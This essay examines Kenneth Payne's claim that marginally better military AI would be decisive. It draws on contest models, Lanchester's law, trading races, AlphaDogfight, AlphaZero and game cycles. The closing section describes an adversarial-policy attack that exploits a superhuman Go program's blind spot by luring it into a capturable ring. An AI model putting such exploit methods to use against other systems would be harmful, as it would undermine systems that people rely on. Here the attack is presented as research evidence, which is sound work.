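# Does the best AI beat all the rest? Small margins, growing leads and lock-in

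## The claim that the best algorithm will beat all the rest

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI). When two opponents both have it, it is an open question whether slightly better AI would give one side a slight advantage or a complete one. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, argued in "Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?" (*Survival*, 2018) that the advantage could well be complete. He wrote that the most important distinction in military AI would be between the best algorithm and the rest.

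The argument takes up about two pages (23 to 25) of a long comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Payne makes several claims there, some about engineering and some about war, and one could be true even if another is false.

### How developers make one system better than another

An algorithm in the ordinary sense is a set of instructions that a programmer writes down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, explains that developers instead build today's strongest AI systems with deep learning, a method in which a model learns from examples. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and every connection has a strength, called its weight. Developers run examples through the layers. A language model, for instance, receives a stretch of text and has to predict what comes next. When the model gets it wrong, the training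 procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these corrections, the layers respond to patterns that no programmer specified. In an image model, the first layers pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Developers then refine the model in further rounds, known as post-training.

The amount of calculation all this takes is usually called compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic) in 2025, according to an estimate from *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine that did a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to finish a run of that size. *International AI Safety Report 2026*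 says that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when a model is used, and less from making models larger.

Two sides could run the same code and still have systems of different quality, because one had better data or more chips, or let its system work longer on each answer. Payne's phrase "the best algorithm" therefore makes most sense today as shorthand for the best trained system and the resources behind it.

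The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the few developers that build them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by what systems can do. It sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute, because the boundary moves as technology progresses and as systems gain tools and permissions. A model that stays the same can therefore drop out of the frontier as others improve.

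### Payne's argument

Payne expected AI to help armies scout, manoeuvre and deceive, then concentrate their forces quickly and strike with precision. He thought that effective AI would probably outmatch older kinds of military power. He also argued that, among forces that all have AI, a marginal advantage is likely to have a disproportionate effect, because small advantages in the speed and accuracy of decisions can turn into dominance. He concluded that "marginal quality might prove totally decisive", and that, other things being equal, the higher-quality system should defeat its inferior rivals comprehensively.

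In the article, Payne cited programs that had beaten people at Go and poker, and one that had outperformed an experienced military pilot in simulated air combat. None of these contests set a good AI against a slightly better one, so his claim that a small advantage leads to dominance rests on reasoning about speed and accuracy alone.

Payne contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Even a crude nuclear arsenal like North Korea's can deter a far more sophisticated adversary. To explain why, Payne drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held that nuclear weapons threaten an aggressor with punishment, whereas conventional defences stop him from getting what he wants. A few warheads that are sure to arrive are punishment enough, and above that threshold better weapons add little to deterrence. If AI serves mainly to outfight an opponent, it has no such threshold, because even an excellent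 system is at a disadvantage against a better one.

The contrast is less clear-cut than this, because a crude arsenal is good enough only while the other side's AI cannot locate it. Payne himself observed later in the same article that AI improves the chances of a successful first strike against a small nuclear arsenal. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that AI could potentially find and destroy North Korea's few missiles and warheads. He did not think that anyone could do the same to the United States.

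The claim is also conditional on "other things being equal", meaning that two forces have the same number of aircraft, the same stocks of munitions and equally competent commanders, and differ only in the quality of their AI. Real opponents are rarely so evenly matched, and a large enough advantage in numbers could outweigh a small one in software. It is also not obvious that AI systems can be ranked from best to worst. Payne expected the first military AIs to be tactical specialists, thought that narrow systems might outperform more general ones in their own field for a long time, and noted that a state could be ahead in some military uses of AI and behind in others. If so, different states may have the best algorithms for different uses.

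### Rewards that go by rank

Economists had described a similar disproportion in markets decades earlier. Sherwin Rosen pioneered the subject in 1981 with "The Economics of Superstars". According to Moshe Adler's *Stardom and Talent* (2005), Rosen believed that superstars owe their position to greater talent, but that the differences in success are far greater than the differences in talent.

Robert Frank and Philip Cook's encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* begins with the ordinary case, in which pay is proportional to performance. A worker on piece rates who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1 per cent more than a colleague who assembles 100. This proportion can break down for two reasons. First, quantity often cannot make up for quality. Two average surgeons, for example, are a poor substitute for one gifted surgeon. Second, technology can let the best performer serve everyone.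 A household that can play a recording of the finest singer in the world has little reason to settle for one who is nearly as good, so the second-best singer may be barely worse and still lose most of the audience.

Kirkus Reviews, reviewing *The Winner-Take-All Society*, the 1995 book by the same two economists, says that in such markets reward depends on relative performance and most of it goes to a few people at the top. We can call a reward positional if it depends on rank and not on how good the performance is in itself. We can call a contest winner-take-most if the leader's share far exceeds its margin in quality, though rivals keep something. A race with prizes of 100, 90 and 80 pounds is positional but hardly winner-take-most. Payne's claim needs both features, since he holds that the result of a fight depends on whose AI is better and that the better side gets nearly everything.

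Positional rewards can also lead competitors to put in more effort than is efficient. Hopkins and Kornienko (2010) find this in *Which Inequality?*, where they analyse a tournament with prizes awarded by rank, so that whoever takes a top place shuts somebody else out of it. Frank and Cook describe costly investments that cancel one another out, and compare remedies such as the ban on steroids in sport to arms control. Military competition fits this description rather well.

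The economics does not prove Payne's point, however. Rosen's singers earn enormous rewards because millions of listeners each choose the best recording, and war has no equivalent of that choice. If small margins decide battles, something in the fighting itself must magnify them. Economists also dispute Rosen's account of markets. Adler, who published a rival account in 1985, writes that there is no agreement on how talent and success are related in the arts. If that is right, enormous success is weak evidence that the winner was better than the rest, and the same caution applies to a technology that dominates its field.

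### Two meanings of "non-linear"

Payne also wrote that the route to dominant AI "need not be linear". The phrase is easy to misread because people in this debate use "non-linear" for two unrelated ideas.

One idea concerns how the reward depends on the margin in quality by which one system leads another. If the reward is linear, meaning proportional to the margin, a lead of 2 per cent earns twice as much as a lead of 1 per cent, and a tiny lead earns almost nothing. At the opposite extreme, the leader receives the whole prize however small its lead. Payne's "totally decisive" margin lies near that extreme. The essayist Gwern uses the same idea in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, where he faults critics of AI risk for ignoring "nonlinear returns to small intelligence advantages".

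The other idea, which is what Payne meant by the route, is that designs need not improve steadily until they reach the best one. Engineers may perfect an approach that can't be taken any further while neglecting a more promising one, or progress may suddenly speed up.

Neither idea implies the other. Sprinters improve steadily, by hundredths of a second, yet one hundredth can decide a gold medal. A trade may also lurch from one dead end to the next while its members earn in proportion to the quality of their work. Evidence that small margins decide contests therefore does not show whether the winning design is the best that anyone could have built.

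### The two futures

Payne sketched two ways in which an early lead might become permanent. In one, the leading system is a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better, very different design exists. He thought that such a system, if advanced enough, might beat its rivals so decisively that it holds back other approaches, but he did not explain how. The winner might defeat or intimidate the states that would have developed the alternatives, or nobody might pay for research into a method that loses every trial. Such a loss of funding could happen in peacetime, without any military involvement.

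In the other future, the leader's margin grows. Payne wrote that a marginal advantage "may accelerate", perhaps leading to a superintelligent system capable of more flexible and self-directed learning. The most dangerous scenario, he wrote, is one in which a single power threatens to dominate and its rivals take great risks to prevent it. A nuclear deterrent would reduce the danger, unless the leader's AI had removed its rivals' ability to retaliate. If AI quickly overtook older kinds of military power, the world might go from several great powers to one with unprecedented speed.

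Each future would produce different evidence. In a stymied field, research would narrow around one design, even if the leader had stopped pulling away. With an accelerating lead, the gap between the leader and the rest would widen from one year to the next.

### Payne's hedges

People can easily quote Payne's line about the best algorithm without its qualifications. He wrote that marginal quality "might" prove decisive. He said that the temporary advantage from a local optimum will not necessarily prevent better approaches from emerging, before describing how that optimum could stymie its competitors. He also said that the whole effect on the balance of power depends on how fast states acquire AI and how hard it is for others to follow.

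Payne's most important hedge is that, before a war, nobody may know whose AI is best. This uncertainty could leave room for brinkmanship, and so for miscalculation, which he considered perhaps more likely than a race to dominance. That weakens his own argument, because a state can get its way by threats only if the other side believes it would lose. A marginal lead in software is about as hard to display as any military advantage could be, so it might decide a war without helping to prevent it.

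By 2021 he sounded even more guarded. He told the Carnegie Council that there was a lot of hype about AI, and "a lot of snake oil as well", though he still expected dramatic changes in warfare. He thought uncertainty about which countries would be better at AI was feeding an arms race. He said that armed forces which buy AI from abroad have a system only as competitive as its last upgrade, which suggests that such an edge needs constant renewal. He also considered AI brilliant at tactics but poor at strategy, "for now, at least". He revisited that judgement in 2026, when he ran AI models against one another in a simulated crisis.

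### The chain of claims

Payne asserted much less than the strong conclusion that whoever has the best AI will come to dominate and stay dominant. That conclusion requires five claims all to be true. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Payne offered the third and fourth claims as alternatives, and a weaker conclusion would need only one of them.

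1. A small margin in quality is enough to win, and to win decisively.
2. The winner is still ahead after its rivals have had time to study, copy or buy what beat them.
3. The lead feeds on itself, so that the gap grows.
4. The leader's success stops others from developing different and possibly better approaches.
5. A lead in AI turns into power over other states, despite their numbers, their geography and their nuclear weapons.

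## How a small margin in quality becomes a decisive win

How much a small advantage matters depends on the kind of contest. A slightly faster sprinter may win almost every race against a rival by a tenth of a second, while a slightly better chess player still loses many games to a nearly equal opponent. Payne expected small advantages in speed and accuracy to turn into dominance, but he did not describe what in the fighting would magnify them.

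A contest can magnify a small margin in quality if luck plays little part in each encounter, if the two sides meet repeatedly, or if early losses weaken one side for the rest of the fight. Each case has a simple formula in which a small margin can become a large one, but the formulas differ sharply in how easily an opponent with more resources can cancel the advantage.

### The part that luck plays

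Economists who study lobbying and conflict use what they call a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version in 1980 to analyse people who spend money in pursuit of political favours, and Jack Hirshleifer applied it to armed conflict. If qA and qB stand for the quality of two systems, system A wins with probability

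qA^m / (qA^m + qB^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. When m is 0, quality makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. When m is 1, each side's chance is proportional to its quality. As m grows, the better side's chance approaches certainty, however small its margin in quality.

Suppose that A is 10 per cent better than B, so that the ratio of their qualities is 1.1. At m = 1, A wins with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52 per cent. At m = 10, we raise 1.1 to the tenth power, which gives about 2.59, and A's chance is 2.59/3.59, or 72 per cent. At m = 50 it is above 99 per cent. Smaller edges need more decisive contests:

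| A's edge in quality | A's chance at m = 1 | at m = 10 | at m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 50.2% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 5 per cent | 51.2% | 62.0% | 92.0% |
| 10 per cent | 52.4% | 72.2% | 99.2% |

We can read m as a measure of how little luck affects the outcome. If two sprinters' times vary by several per cent from day to day, the one who is 1 per cent faster on average wins only slightly more than half of their races. If their times vary by a tenth of a per cent, the faster sprinter wins nearly all of them. Weather, false reports and breakdowns add luck to a battle, so a small margin in quality may well be less decisive in combat than in a race. Better AI might remove some of that luck, for instance by combining reports from many sensors, and then m would rise as both sides' AI improved.

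At m = 1 the formula is identical to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank items from the results of paired comparisons. The same model lies behind Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. To get from one to the other, we define a player's rating R as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of q. Substituting this into the formula gives A's expected score:

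1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

A draw counts as half a win. Players with equal ratings each expect to score 50 per cent, a player 100 points ahead expects 64 per cent, and a player 400 points ahead expects 91 per cent. Arpad Elo himself assumed that a player's performances follow a bell curve, and *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account of a simulated air-combat tournament, describes the system in that form. The bell-curve version gives nearly the same results as the figures above unless the gap in ratings is very large.

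Elo ratings are calculated from results alone, so they cannot show how much better one system is than another, which matters a good deal for Payne's claim. A 10 per cent edge in quality is worth about 17 Elo points at m = 1 and about 166 points at m = 10. A lead of 166 points may therefore mean that one system is 10 per cent better in a fairly decisive contest, or that it is 2.6 times as good in a contest with a lot of luck. To show that a small margin was enough to win, researchers have to measure the margin separately, in microseconds, degrees of aim or hours of training.

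### Many rounds

Most conflicts consist of more than one encounter. In a classic problem known as the gambler's ruin, two players start with n tokens each. The loser of every round hands a token to the winner, and they play until one of them has none left. If A wins each round with probability p, A's chance of ruining B is

p^n / (p^n + (1 − p)^n)

A player who wins 55 per cent of rounds, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, ruins an equally rich opponent 88 per cent of the time if each starts with 10 tokens, and 99 per cent of the time if each starts with 25. These probabilities follow the contest success function, with the number of tokens each player starts with in place of m. A long series of rounds that depend heavily on luck can therefore be exactly as decisive as one round that hardly depends on luck. A player with the 10 per cent edge wins only 52 per cent of single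 rounds at m = 1, but 99 per cent of matches in which each player starts with 50 tokens.

The long series takes time, however. With 10 tokens each and a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, the match lasts about 76 rounds on average, and with 25 tokens it lasts about 247. The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout, but a real opponent who keeps losing will look for the reason. If he finds it after 30 rounds, he may have lost only a few tokens. Repetition therefore helps a side more when its advantage is hard to understand or copy.

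Starting wealth matters surprisingly little in this game. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round and only four tokens is more likely than not to ruin an opponent who has a million. With ten tokens, the chance rises to about 87 per cent. This is because the winner of each round keeps what the loser gives up, so the better player tends to grow richer. The game describes firms competing for capital fairly well, but it fits war less well, because an aircraft that one side shoots down doesn't join the other side's air force. If lost tokens disappeared instead, 100 tokens in the hands of the better player would be about evenly matched with 122 in the hands of the worse.

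### Losses that feed on themselves

The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled the case in which everyone fights at once. During the First World War he published equations for a battle in which each side's rate of loss depends on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective each of them is. If A and B are the numbers of surviving units and α and β their effectiveness, then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

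These equations imply that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

Suppose two forces have 100 aircraft each and A's are 10 per cent more effective, so that α is 1.1 and β is 1. The constant is 1.1 × 10,000 − 10,000, or 1,000. When B has no aircraft left, 1.1A² must still equal 1,000, so A has about 30, almost a third of its original force. Even an edge of 1 per cent leaves A with about 10 aircraft and B with none, because the model leaves out luck.

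The battle looks close for most of its length. When B is down to 75 aircraft, A has about 78, and when B is down to 50, A has 56. The gap then widens quickly. A has 38 aircraft when B has 25, and 30 when B has none. A's decisive win therefore depends on both sides fighting to the end. If B's commander broke off the fight after losing half his force, he would have lost 50 aircraft to A's 44, which is hardly a decisive defeat.

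The result depends even more on the two forces being the same size. The law squares numbers but not effectiveness, so B can cancel A's 10 per cent advantage with 5 per cent more aircraft (the square root of 1.1 is about 1.05). With 110 aircraft, B wins and has about 33 left. Payne made his claim subject to "other things being equal", and under the square law it depends mostly on that condition. The better AI wins comprehensively if the forces match to within a few per cent, but the other side can reverse the outcome by ordering slightly more aircraft.

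The same law can also be used to support Payne. Suppose the two sides have equal weapons and 100 aircraft each, but A fights B's force one half at a time. A destroys the first 50 and has about 87 aircraft left, then destroys the other 50 and has about 71. Catching the enemy divided is worth far more than shooting 10 per cent better. Payne expected AI to help forces manoeuvre, deceive and concentrate quickly. If a better system regularly produced this kind of local superiority, its advantage would come from outnumbering the enemy in each fight, and 5 per cent more aircraft on the other side would not be enough to cancel it. This assumes that every unit can find and fire at the enemy, and how far real battles follow the law is a separate question.

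### Trading races, where microseconds decide

High-frequency trading firms use computers to trade at great speed. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain for an instant on others. Traders race to take these outdated offers, a practice economists call latency arbitrage, while the firms that posted them race to cancel them. Researchers can measure the speed of each attempt directly.

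Ordinary market data include only the winners, because an attempt that arrives too late changes nothing on the exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, had data that also included the losers. After a request from Britain's financial regulator, the London Stock Exchange provided every message between it and traders about shares in the FTSE 350 index over nine weeks in 2015. The usable data covered 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages. The economists looked for moments when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price and some succeeded while others failed.

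The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median was 46 microseconds. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Those races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for about 22 per cent of the day's trading volume.

The exchange's rules made these tiny gaps decisive. Its computer processed the requests for each share one at a time, in the order it received them, so the first could take everything on offer and the next might get nothing. The earlier message won except about 4 per cent of the time, when small random delays inside the exchange let the later one through first.

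A gap of 5 to 10 microseconds was a substantial fraction of a fast firm's reaction time. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that such a firm needed at least about 17 microseconds to react to a private message from the exchange.

The average race was worth little too, at about £2, or slightly more than half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move). In roughly a fifth of races, the trade showed a loss one second later. The money comes from volume, and the study's extrapolation to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year.

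No single firm won all the races. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of wins and more than 80 per cent of losses. Among FTSE 100 shares, the most successful firm won 21 per cent of races and was the first loser in another 18 per cent. The second most successful won 18 per cent and was the first loser in 27 per cent. Each race had a clear winner, but the winner changed from race to race, partly by chance and perhaps partly because different firms were quicker with different kinds of news. Even when a small lead decides each contest, one side dominates only if it is ahead nearly every time.

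The larger gap was between those six and everyone else. Other market participants had posted 58 per cent of the offers that traders took in races, but did only about 20 per cent of the taking. A firm slightly slower than the leaders could still win often, whereas one that was well behind mostly supplied the outdated offers that others raced for. This is mixed evidence for Payne's claim, since it suggests that a state might need to be among the leaders but not necessarily first.

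An exchange can also change its rules to make races less decisive, whereas countries at war have no equivalent body to do this for them. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and processes them together, so a few microseconds no longer matter. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that removing latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent.

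### AlphaDogfight, where the simulator rewarded aim

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had each built an AI agent to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat against another F-16. According to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020), fights against the organisers' agents made up 20 per cent of the qualifying score, and fights between the teams made up the rest. The top four teams went on to a knockout round.

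Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, came first. Lockheed Martin was second, followed by Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, EpiSci and Perspecta Labs. According to DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory ran the event, Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-finals and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4 in the final.

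A score of 16 to 4 corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, but twenty fights are too few to measure it precisely. If the fights were independent, Heron's true winning rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. An agent that wins only 55 per cent of its fights would do at least as well as Heron did about one time in fifty. The two best teams in the field were therefore probably some distance apart in results, but the gap in quality is harder to know because the simulator's rules magnified one particular skill.

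*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) described those rules from the Lockheed team's point of view. Both agents flew the same aircraft. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health without sensor error, and each could adjust its controls 50 times a second. An agent did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of the agent's own nose, and it did damage faster at closer range. The simulator didn't model individual shots, so an agent only had to point its aircraft accurately.

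Under such rules, a system that aims slightly better can end the fight before anything else matters. Heron's agent specialised in precise head-on attacks, which DeMay and colleagues considered a key to its success. Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school who co-hosted the event, described the agent's targeting as "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). He also cautioned that no pilot in real combat has perfect information about both aircraft. With noisy sensors, the more accurate agent would often have aimed at the wrong place. The contest also had no missiles or wingmen.

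After the final, Heron's agent fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won 5 to 0. Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, flew in virtual reality and lasted well beyond the opening passes only in the last fight. The result drew more attention than the final did, but it is less useful as a test of Payne's claim. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5 to 0. Heron's agent had beaten Lockheed's 16 to 4, yet the two had identical scores against human pilots. Matches against humans can therefore show that two systems are both very good without showing which would win a war against the other.

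The Lockheed team also ran the same agent on a different type of graphics chip, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million, a margin far smaller than any difference between companies. The differences built up over thousands of control adjustments and sometimes reversed the result of a fight. The engineers solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. The fights were extremely sensitive to small differences, but rounding errors favour neither side consistently, so this sensitivity acts as luck and makes a contest less decisive.

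Lockheed's team came close to testing a small margin in quality directly when it ran successive versions of its agent in 300 fights against three fixed opponents. Two versions that differed by a single day of training finished with 116 and 134 more wins than losses, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version with a simpler design had only 52 more wins than losses. The advantage became large over a series of redesigns, but one extra day of training made no decisive difference.

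AlphaDogfight is now six years old, and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quoted the programme manager on the "limited environment" of the simulation. The work moved on to real aircraft under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which aims to make pilots trust AI with tactical tasks. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a demonstration with the X-62A VISTA, an aircraft modified to test new AI behaviour in flight. The programme's industrial partners included Lockheed Martin and EpiSci, which had finished second and seventh in the tournament. Heron's agent had beaten every rival, but the win evidently did not bring Heron all of the later work.

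### AlphaZero and Stockfish, where the loser could usually draw

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In chess it played Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which was built on rules and evaluations that people had refined by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games in their first match, drew 72 and lost none. Moving first mattered a great deal, as AlphaZero won 25 of its 50 games with white and only 3 of its 50 with black.

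*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a later, longer match of 1,000 games, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. The other 839 were draws. Whether the match looks like a rout or a fairly close contest depends on how draws are counted. AlphaZero won 96 per cent of the games that had a winner. On the usual count, with half a point for each draw, *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5, which is 57 per cent and corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points.

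The difference arises because a somewhat worse chess player can often reach a position that neither side can win, which the rules count as a draw. Many experts believe that perfect play by both sides also leads to a draw. Silver and colleagues noted in 2017 that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess, compared with shogi or Go. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91 per cent of its games in the later match against Elmo, a champion program. The comparison isn't clean, because Elmo may have been a weaker opponent than Stockfish, but draws are much rarer in shogi, so the worse side has fewer ways to avoid losing.

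Payne wrote that the better system should defeat its rivals comprehensively, but Stockfish, clearly the weaker system in this match, avoided defeat in 845 of 1,000 games. A draw may satisfy a defender who only needs to avoid losing, though it does little for an attacker who must win. A marginal advantage in AI is therefore worth less in a conflict that can end in a draw.

The match conditions also affected the result. In 2017 each program had exactly one minute per move, while in 2018 each had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which it could divide unevenly among its moves. AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the 2017 match and 57 per cent in the 2018 match. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reported that a version of Stockfish with a strong library of opening moves won a substantial number of games as white, though AlphaZero still won that match.

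AlphaZero's margin in quality is also hard to measure, because the two programs ran on different kinds of chip. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but evaluated them far more accurately. McGourty adds that AlphaZero won even with a tenth of the thinking time. On that evidence, its advantage may have been large. It did not last, since Stockfish's developers later built a neural network into their program.

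AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, better illustrates how small margins accumulate. After each round of training, the developers matched the new version against the best one so far. If the new version won at least 55 per cent of the games, a lead of about 35 Elo points, it took over and generated all the games from which later versions learned. Twenty such replacements, each by the minimum margin, would add up to about 700 points, enough for the last version to expect to score 98 per cent against the first. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero did without this test, updating a single network continually, and still came out slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero. The 700-point total also assumes, as every Elo rating does, that a player who beats the previous champion would beat all the earlier ones too. That assumption fails if A usually beats B and B usually beats C,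 but C usually beats A.

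## When the best algorithm loses

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so none of the three is the best. Game theorists call this pattern a cycle, or non-transitivity, even if each option beats the next only most of the time. Payne's distinction between the best algorithm and the rest makes sense only if cycles are rare among the strongest systems, or too weak to matter.

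Cycles arise easily in problems that resemble war. In Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists use as a simple model of conflict, two commanders with equal forces each divide them among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the commander who wins more battlefields wins the game. Suppose each commander has six units to divide among three battlefields. Sending 3, 3 and 0 beats sending 2, 2 and 2, by two battlefields to one. Sending 4, 1 and 1 beats 3, 3 and 0 by the same score, but loses to 2, 2 and 2. Because the armies are identical, the result depends only on which plans the two commanders choose.

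### The spinning top

Most contests reward skill more than Blotto does. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a picture of how skill and cycles combine, with every way of playing a game arranged inside a spinning top. Stronger strategies sit higher, and a strategy generally beats those well below it. The width at each height represents the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The spinning top is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to everything, widest at middling strength, and narrow again near perfect play. A middling chess player may do well against one opening and badly against another, whereas a very strong player has fewer such weaknesses.

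Czarnecki and colleagues proved part of this by describing strategies that form very long cycles in a large class of games. Each strategy has a number, which its player signals through the opening moves. Once both players know which strategy they are facing, they look up the intended winner in a shared table, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle. The number of strategies that fit in the table depends on how much the players can communicate while either of them can still win. It is 47 for noughts and crosses and at least 2^1000 for Go.

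Nobody who was trying to win would play these strategies. The theorem shows that the middle of the spinning top contains enormous cycles but, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that the tip is narrow. Their evidence for a narrow tip comes from measurements in nine games, including Connect Four, Go and the computer game StarCraft II. For most of the games, they took standard search programs, varied how far ahead each one looked, and added some that tried to lose. They matched the resulting players, about 1,000 per game, against one another and sorted them into layers. The top layer contained the strategies a player would need to mix at random so that no opponent in the sample could expect to beat the mixture. They then removed that layer and repeated the procedure on the rest.

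In all nine games, the layers were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the weakest and strongest ends. This evidence is limited, because the Go board was only three by three points instead of the usual nineteen by nineteen, and a thousand programs are a very small sample of the possible strategies. Even on that board, the strongest layer contained more than one strategy.

Blotto did not have the spinning-top shape. Its layers kept growing as play improved, because a better commander has to mix more plans to stay unpredictable. Czarnecki and colleagues regard Blotto as a game for theorists, and they expect the spinning top in games that people enjoy, where practice helps and several styles work. War was not selected for being enjoyable, so it may resemble chess in some respects, such as a duel between two aircraft, and Blotto in others, such as deciding where to send them.

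If the picture is right, two AI systems that are good but far from perfect belong in the wide part of the top. One of them could beat almost every other system and still lose to its main rival. A developer who trains each new version to beat the rival's latest could also go in circles, ending up with a system that the rival's discarded version would have beaten. The problem should fade as both sides approach perfect play. But outside small games nobody can calculate perfect play, so nobody can tell how close a military system has come to it.

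### Chess players and their ratings

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion games between people on two chess websites. They grouped the players into bands by rating, worked out the average result between each pair of bands, and counted the cycles of three. Cycles were most numerous at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and rarer above and below. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that many players get stuck at these ratings because they have to learn to beat so many different styles.

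This is stronger evidence for a wide middle than for a narrow tip. When two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that the ratings predicted, and these predictions cannot form a cycle. Very strong players are scarce, so a larger share of their results was probably filled in this way, which would lower the count of cycles near the top regardless of how many there really were. Each band also averages over many people, which hides any cycles among individuals.

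Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score, cannot represent a cycle. If rock, paper and scissors played one another equally often, all three would have the same rating, and the formula would predict an even chance in matches whose result is certain. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that the ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle, because the formula assumes that A's lead over B plus B's lead over C equals A's lead over C.

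Suppose that A wins 55 per cent of games against B and 55 per cent against C, while B wins 95 per cent against C. A wins more often than it loses against both opponents, so it is the best player in any ordinary sense. But if all three meet equally often, B scores more points in total because it beats C far more often than A does. Fitting Elo ratings to these results puts B about 77 points ahead of A and predicts that B will win 61 per cent of games against A, when it actually wins 45 per cent. An air force that chose its AI by results against a range of practice opponents could make the same mistake and buy the system that beats weak opponents most often over the one that would beat its main enemy.

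### A superhuman Go program that loses to a bad player

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat it. Most Go programs learn by playing against themselves, but this adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose responses it could query without limit. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

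The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much a program searches before it moves, and at this setting KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily.

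The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. A human player who saw the danger could avoid it fairly easily. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often lowers the estimate only one move before it loses the ring. It had practised against opponents that played as it did, and evidently learned too little from those games about judging rings. Despite its excellent results against ordinary opponents, KataGo still had a weakness serious enough for an opponent to win by exploiting it alone.

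Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that very strong programs fall into a mostly consistent order. The spinning top might still be accurate if KataGo, though superhuman, is far from perfect play. The measurements behind it may also have missed this kind of cycle, because they used general search programs that hadn't trained to exploit one particular opponent, whereas an enemy in war would have every reason to train that way.

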